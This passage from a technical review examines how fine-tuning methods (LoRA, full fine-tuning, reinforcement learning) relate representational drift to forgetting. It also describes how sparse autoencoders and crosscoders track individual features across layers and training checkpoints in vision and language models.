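- In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so LoRA must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.
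- In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning on satellite images reached 97.2% accuracy but kept only 41.2% of the model's original accuracy on CIFAR-100. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%.
- *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the methods at equal performance on the new task. Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA and also moved the first task's features further.

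The last comparison is the best evidence that lower drift and less forgetting go together, because neither method could look better just by learning less. But the learning rate can matter as much as the method. In the CLIP study, larger learning rates caused larger internal changes, and raising the rate cut the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy retained after full fine-tuning from 55.0% to 3.7%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings but the most in one of the others, where the selected LoRA run had an unusually high learning rate.

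LoRA doesn't always cause less drift than full fine-tuning. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) first found that, as expected, LoRA preserved the early blocks of an image model while full fine-tuning changed all of them. But that analysis used different ranks and numbers of images for its two kinds of medical image. When the researchers repeated it with matched settings, LoRA drifted further than full fine-tuning in every block. They attribute this to the learning rates, which were smaller in the lower layers for full fine-tuning but the same at every depth for LoRA.

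### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on answers supplied from outside, and reinforcement learning, which has the model generate its own answers and rewards the correct ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on maths, science questions and using software tools. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost a good deal.

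The representations followed the same pattern. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their CKNNA similarity to those of the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. CKNNA is a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Because the paragraphs had nothing to do with the new tasks, the low score suggests that supervised fine-tuning also changed how the model represents unrelated text.

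Lower drift went with less forgetting in this experiment, but drift only moderately predicted forgetting in a second one. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so the task had many equally good solutions. They trained many versions of the network and checked how well different quantities predicted the drop in accuracy.

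| Quantity | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original outputs | 0.96 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities π have moved from the original ones, π₀. For an input x, it is

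KL = Σ π₀(y|x) · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task, so computing it requires no old data. In the language models it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The same amount of activation change could come with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. The changes were distances in fixed coordinates, which count a harmless rotation of the activations as drift. The comparison didn't include CKA or CKNNA, which might have predicted forgetting better.

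Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the digit labels to be always correct and as close as possible to the original model's outputs. So reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be what protects old abilities. It may do well because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give.

### From images and text to robot control

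Fine-tuning can change a model's representations of one kind of input much more than another. *VLA-Trace* compared two robot-control models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, across three stages: the original vision-language model, general robot training, and fine-tuning on specific tasks. The CKA between stages, averaged over layers, fell most for text in π0.5. In OpenVLA, text representations stayed relatively stable, while those of images, and of images and text together, changed more.

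To find out which inputs the two models used, the researchers blocked attention to either the text or the images while the models generated actions. They measured how often each model succeeded on simulated robot tasks.

| Blocked input | π0.5, long tasks | π0.5, object tasks | OpenVLA, long tasks | OpenVLA, object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 99.5% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Text | 39.0% | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
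| Images | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 32.5% |

At this point, neither model depended most on the representations that had drifted most. π0.5's text representations had changed the most, but it could still do the object tasks without text. OpenVLA always failed without text, although its text representations had been fairly stable. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenVLA's failure doesn't prove that it was following the instruction closely, because blocking the text also removed its fixed prompt wording.

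*VLA-Trace* doesn't measure whether the models lost their earlier abilities, so we can't tell from its results whether the models forgot less about the inputs with less drift. Testing the robot models on ordinary questions about images would help, but a model trained to output robot actions may fail such a test because it no longer answers in words, even if it still recognises what is in the picture.

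## Following individual features behind the heatmap

A similarity score measures how much a layer has changed but doesn't identify what changed. Suppose a layer represents 20 features, such as fur, wheels and snow, that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across the inputs. If one feature vanishes by a later checkpoint and an unrelated one takes its place, the CKA between the two checkpoints is 19/20, or 0.95. If all 20 features remain and one grows to 2.6 times its old variance, the CKA is also 0.95, so the heatmap cell has the same colour in both cases.

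A feature can also move between layers during training. If layer 8 detects wheels at epoch 10 and layer 6 detects them at epoch 100, a heatmap that compares each layer only with itself across epochs shows that both layers changed, but not that the changes are connected.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they are a poor unit for following features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, it computes

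z = ReLU( W(x − b) + c )

x̂ = Vz + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of V is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at 0. Nobody tells the SAE which features to find, and many of them have no obvious meaning.

Features in SAEs trained on two different checkpoints have arbitrary indices, just as neurons in two networks do. The SAEs may also learn partly different features, since even a new random seed changes the dictionary, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out*.

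A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sources at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. If the sources are checkpoints and xₜ is the activation vector for the same token at checkpoint t, then

f = ReLU( Σₜ Wₜxₜ + c )

x̂ₜ = Vₜf + bₜ

The checkpoints share the strengths f, so feature 500 keeps its number throughout training. Each checkpoint has its own directions Vₜ, and the length of a feature's direction indicates how much the feature contributes at that checkpoint. If the length is near 0 early and large later, the feature emerged during training.

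### Matching features in a vision transformer

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* uses separate SAEs and matches their features afterwards. The researchers trained ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 192 neurons per layer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They trained an SAE with 960 features on the classification token at every layer and sampled epoch, then recorded each feature's activation profile, which lists its strength on each of 50,000 validation images.

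The researchers looked for each feature at other layers and epochs in two ways. First, they applied the feature's original SAE there and computed the rank correlation between the old and new profiles. This can miss a feature whose direction has rotated. Second, they compared the feature's original profile with the profile of every feature in the SAE trained at the new location and kept the highest correlation. This can miss a feature that the second SAE failed to learn. The final score is the larger of the two correlations. Each feature has its own heatmap of layers against epochs, with a score of 1 at the reference point where the researchers found it.

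A feature counts as present wherever its score exceeds half of its best score away from the reference point. The other definitions build on this:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Emergence | The start of the first three sampled epochs in a row with the feature present in some layer |
| Disappearance | The start of a later run of five sampled epochs with the feature absent from every layer, and no lasting return |
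| Migration | The feature's average layer shifts by more than one between the first and last 5% of its active epochs |
| Stability | The average layer shifts by less than half a layer, and at least 70% of the feature's weighted presence is within one layer of its main layer |

Features spread over many layers count as neither migrating nor stable.

The relative threshold is a weakness because it falls when a feature's best match is poor. A feature whose best match elsewhere is 0.9 has to score above 0.45 to count as present, but one whose best match is 0.2 only has to score above 0.1. The second feature may never have existed outside its reference point, yet it can still get an emergence date and a direction of travel. A fixed minimum score, based on the scores of unrelated features, would remove such cases.

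The dates also depend on the sampling. The researchers generally used every epoch within 50 epochs of the reference point and every tenth epoch elsewhere. A feature counts as gone when it is absent from five samples in a row, which cover five epochs near the reference point but span 40 epochs farther away.

### Most migration was towards the input

Features rarely moved to deeper layers, with at most 4% of those from any one layer and epoch doing so. They more often moved to earlier layers, especially in the first part of training, and the average shift reached about 2.5 layers where migration was strongest.

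This could mean that the network learned to compute some features in earlier layers. But skip connections carry a feature onwards once an early layer has computed it, so it may remain in the deep layers too. If a feature is found only in layer 8 at first and later in layers 5 to 8 with equal scores, its average position moves 1.5 layers earlier, and it can count as migrating even though it is still in layer 8.

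Features in the deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than those in the shallow layers, which seems to contradict the bottom-up order in many of the heatmap studies. The two results come from measuring different things, because a feature can keep its place while the layer around it changes. The definition of stability also excludes widely spread features, which were most common in the early layers.

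The learning rates may have contributed too. The training recipe used layer-wise decay with a coefficient of 0.75, which normally gives each layer three-quarters of the learning rate of the layer above. The first of 12 layers would then have about 4% of the last layer's learning rate, and might take longer to settle for that reason alone. Training the same network with equal rates across layers would test this. The researchers trained only one network per dataset and say that stronger claims would need several seeds.

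They also counted how many features responded mainly to one ImageNet class, or to a small group of related classes:

| Reference epoch | Active features | One class | Related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 22 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 35 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 42 |

The share of features specific to one class rose from 8% to 33%, and most of the increase came before epoch 100. The researchers found no notable relationship between a feature's type and whether it moved.

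### One CKA map and the features behind it

The same study compares CKA with its own SAE-based method, using layer 8 at epoch 1 as the reference for both. CKA produces one map, while the SAE-based method produces a separate map for each feature the SAE found there.

The CKA map captures the general trend, but it can't show the different paths that individual features take, because each CKA score combines them into one number. Elsewhere in the study, some features stay in one layer, some spread across several, and some move towards the input.

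The researchers traced one feature from the reference point through later epochs. It responded to tube-like objects, and so did its best matches later in training, which supports the matching method. But they chose the features in the comparison for their diversity, so the maps don't show how common each pattern is.

The methods also weight features differently. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, while every SAE feature gets its own map, however little variance it explains. One could average the feature maps, weighting each by the variance its feature explains, and compare the result with the CKA map. If the two looked alike, CKA would be a fair summary of the features; otherwise, either the dictionary or the matching must be missing something that affects CKA.

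### Choosing checkpoints with a heatmap

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a heatmap to decide where to look for features. For Pythia-1B, they computed the average cosine similarity between middle-layer activations at every pair of checkpoints and tracked the model's accuracy at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the activations changed markedly and accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90%.

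They then trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were set to 0. Dividing the size of each effect by the total over the three checkpoints gives shares like these:

| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
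| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular word fragments. New features kept appearing after accuracy levelled off, so the later changes in the heatmap came at least partly from changes in features that affected the task.

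Bayazit and colleagues warn that their conclusions may depend on which checkpoints they chose. Nearly 99% of training lies between the last two, so comparing them would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared in that interval. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones emerge later.

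### A result that vanished with the first checkpoints

He and colleagues showed how much the choice of checkpoints can matter. They studied the readout (or unembedding), the weight matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in this matrix, so they could fit a crosscoder to the rows at 32 checkpoints without running any text through the model.

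Features were sorted by how the lengths of their directions changed during training. A feature counted as early-decaying if it was strong in the first 62 steps, peaked by about step 200 and was clearly weaker after step 2,243. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features were early-decaying, compared with very few in OLMo-2-7B.

The OLMo checkpoints started at step 150, whereas many Pythia features had peaked between steps 16 and 128, so this apparent difference between the two models may have come from the choice of checkpoints. He et al. therefore fitted a new Pythia-1B dictionary to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, and the early-decaying share fell to 0.02%.

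The later start of the new curves does not by itself explain this result. When the researchers removed the part of the original dictionary's curves before step 256 and classified them again, 25.4% still counted as early-decaying. The new dictionary must therefore have contained different features, presumably because features that mainly help to reconstruct a nearly random readout were no longer useful. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so the finding that a quarter of the features decay early depends on the dictionary and its checkpoints as well as on Pythia.

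The missing checkpoints may not explain the whole difference between the models. In the new Pythia dictionary, 91% of features peaked at the first checkpoint and never fell below half of that peak, while most OLMo features peaked late.

A crosscoder learns from all its checkpoints together, so dropping one can change every feature. In a CKA heatmap, each cell depends on only two checkpoints, so dropping step 0 removes a row and a column and leaves every other score unchanged.

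The pattern in a heatmap can depend on which checkpoints were saved, however. In the two-neuron example with four epochs, the CKA with epoch 0 had fallen to 0.22 by epoch 30 but had risen to 0.95 by epoch 4,000. Someone who had saved only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that the layer had barely changed.

A single odd checkpoint can also look like a phase of training. He and colleagues paired Pythia-1B's hidden states from one step with readouts from others and drew the prediction error as a heatmap. For hidden states from step 47,000, the error was 2.50 with the step-102,000 readout, 5.55 with the step-116,000 readout and 2.95 with the step-130,000 readout. The step-116,000 readout produced a bright column one checkpoint wide. Pythia-160M had no such column, so the cause is probably a fault in that released Pythia-1B checkpoint. The problem is in the readout and doesn't necessarily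 affect maps of hidden states, but any stripe that narrow is a reason to examine the neighbouring checkpoints.

### How much depends on the dictionary

Dictionary settings can change the counts as much as the checkpoints do. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 8,192 features with different penalties on the number of active features. Raising the penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 cut the early-decaying share from 43.2% to 6.8% and raised the persistent share from 1.2% to 82.7%. New random seeds changed the shares by only about one percentage point, but because the penalty changed them so much, agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a count describes the model.

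The timing was much more robust. In 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, the main reorganisation of the readout fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The raw weights, which can be measured without a dictionary, moved most just before this.

Reconstruction error is another limit, because a feature that the SAE fails to learn can look like one that the network has lost. The main Pythia-1B dictionary explained 86% of the variance in the readout rows. But when He and colleagues replaced the final readout with its reconstruction, the model's top prediction stayed the same only 70% of the time, so the missing variance evidently mattered. In the vision transformer study, the SAEs' error was higher in deeper layers and later in training, so features were probably easier to miss there.

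*fmxcoders* finds that in crosscoders trained across layers, only one or two layers effectively drive each feature, even though the lengths of the feature's directions are spread evenly across layers. If the same happens across checkpoints, those lengths would make features look more persistent than they are. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* finds that when a crosscoder compares two models, the features exclusive to one model also tend to be active on many inputs and respond to unrelated things. Features that seem to appear or disappear therefore need more checking than features that persist, for example by looking at the inputs that activate them.

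### Presence and use

A layer can contain a feature that the model doesn't yet use. In an experiment by He and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B was given unfinished sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state could tell whether the subject was singular or plural 93% of the time, but the model chose correctly between "is" and "are" 50% of the time, no better than chance. By step 2,000, both figures were 100%. In small models trained from scratch, raising the readout's learning rate closed a similar gap sooner. A heatmap of hidden states can therefore show a change well before accuracy does.

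Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested use by intervening in seven language models. At eight checkpoints and six layers per model, they split the activations into components and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They adjusted the weights to keep as little as possible while preserving a chosen target. One target was the activations themselves. Another was the model's predictions after the remaining layers had processed the altered activations. These are the median results on held-out text:

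| Target | Total weight kept | Error in the activations | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| Predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

Replacing every activation vector with the average would give an error of 1. The weights chosen to preserve predictions gave an error only slightly below that, yet the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Much of the variance that determines a CKA score may therefore be unnecessary for predicting the next token.

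The 73.0% and 6.6% results aren't directly comparable, because the weights chosen for predictions disturbed the predictions more. The two targets also have different units of error, so the same penalty on total weight affects them differently. A fairer comparison would shrink the first set to 6.6% and measure the damage. Components with larger activations tended to have more influence on the prediction error, with median rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 across the models.

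Despite its title, the study doesn't show when concepts become sufficient, because it sets no threshold for sufficiency and doesn't follow individual components between checkpoints. The chosen weights disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less in EuroBERT-210M, a model trained to fill in masked words. To find when a model uses a particular feature, one could follow the feature with a crosscoder and delete it at each of many checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues did something similar, but they estimated the effects of deletion and used only three checkpoints at a time.
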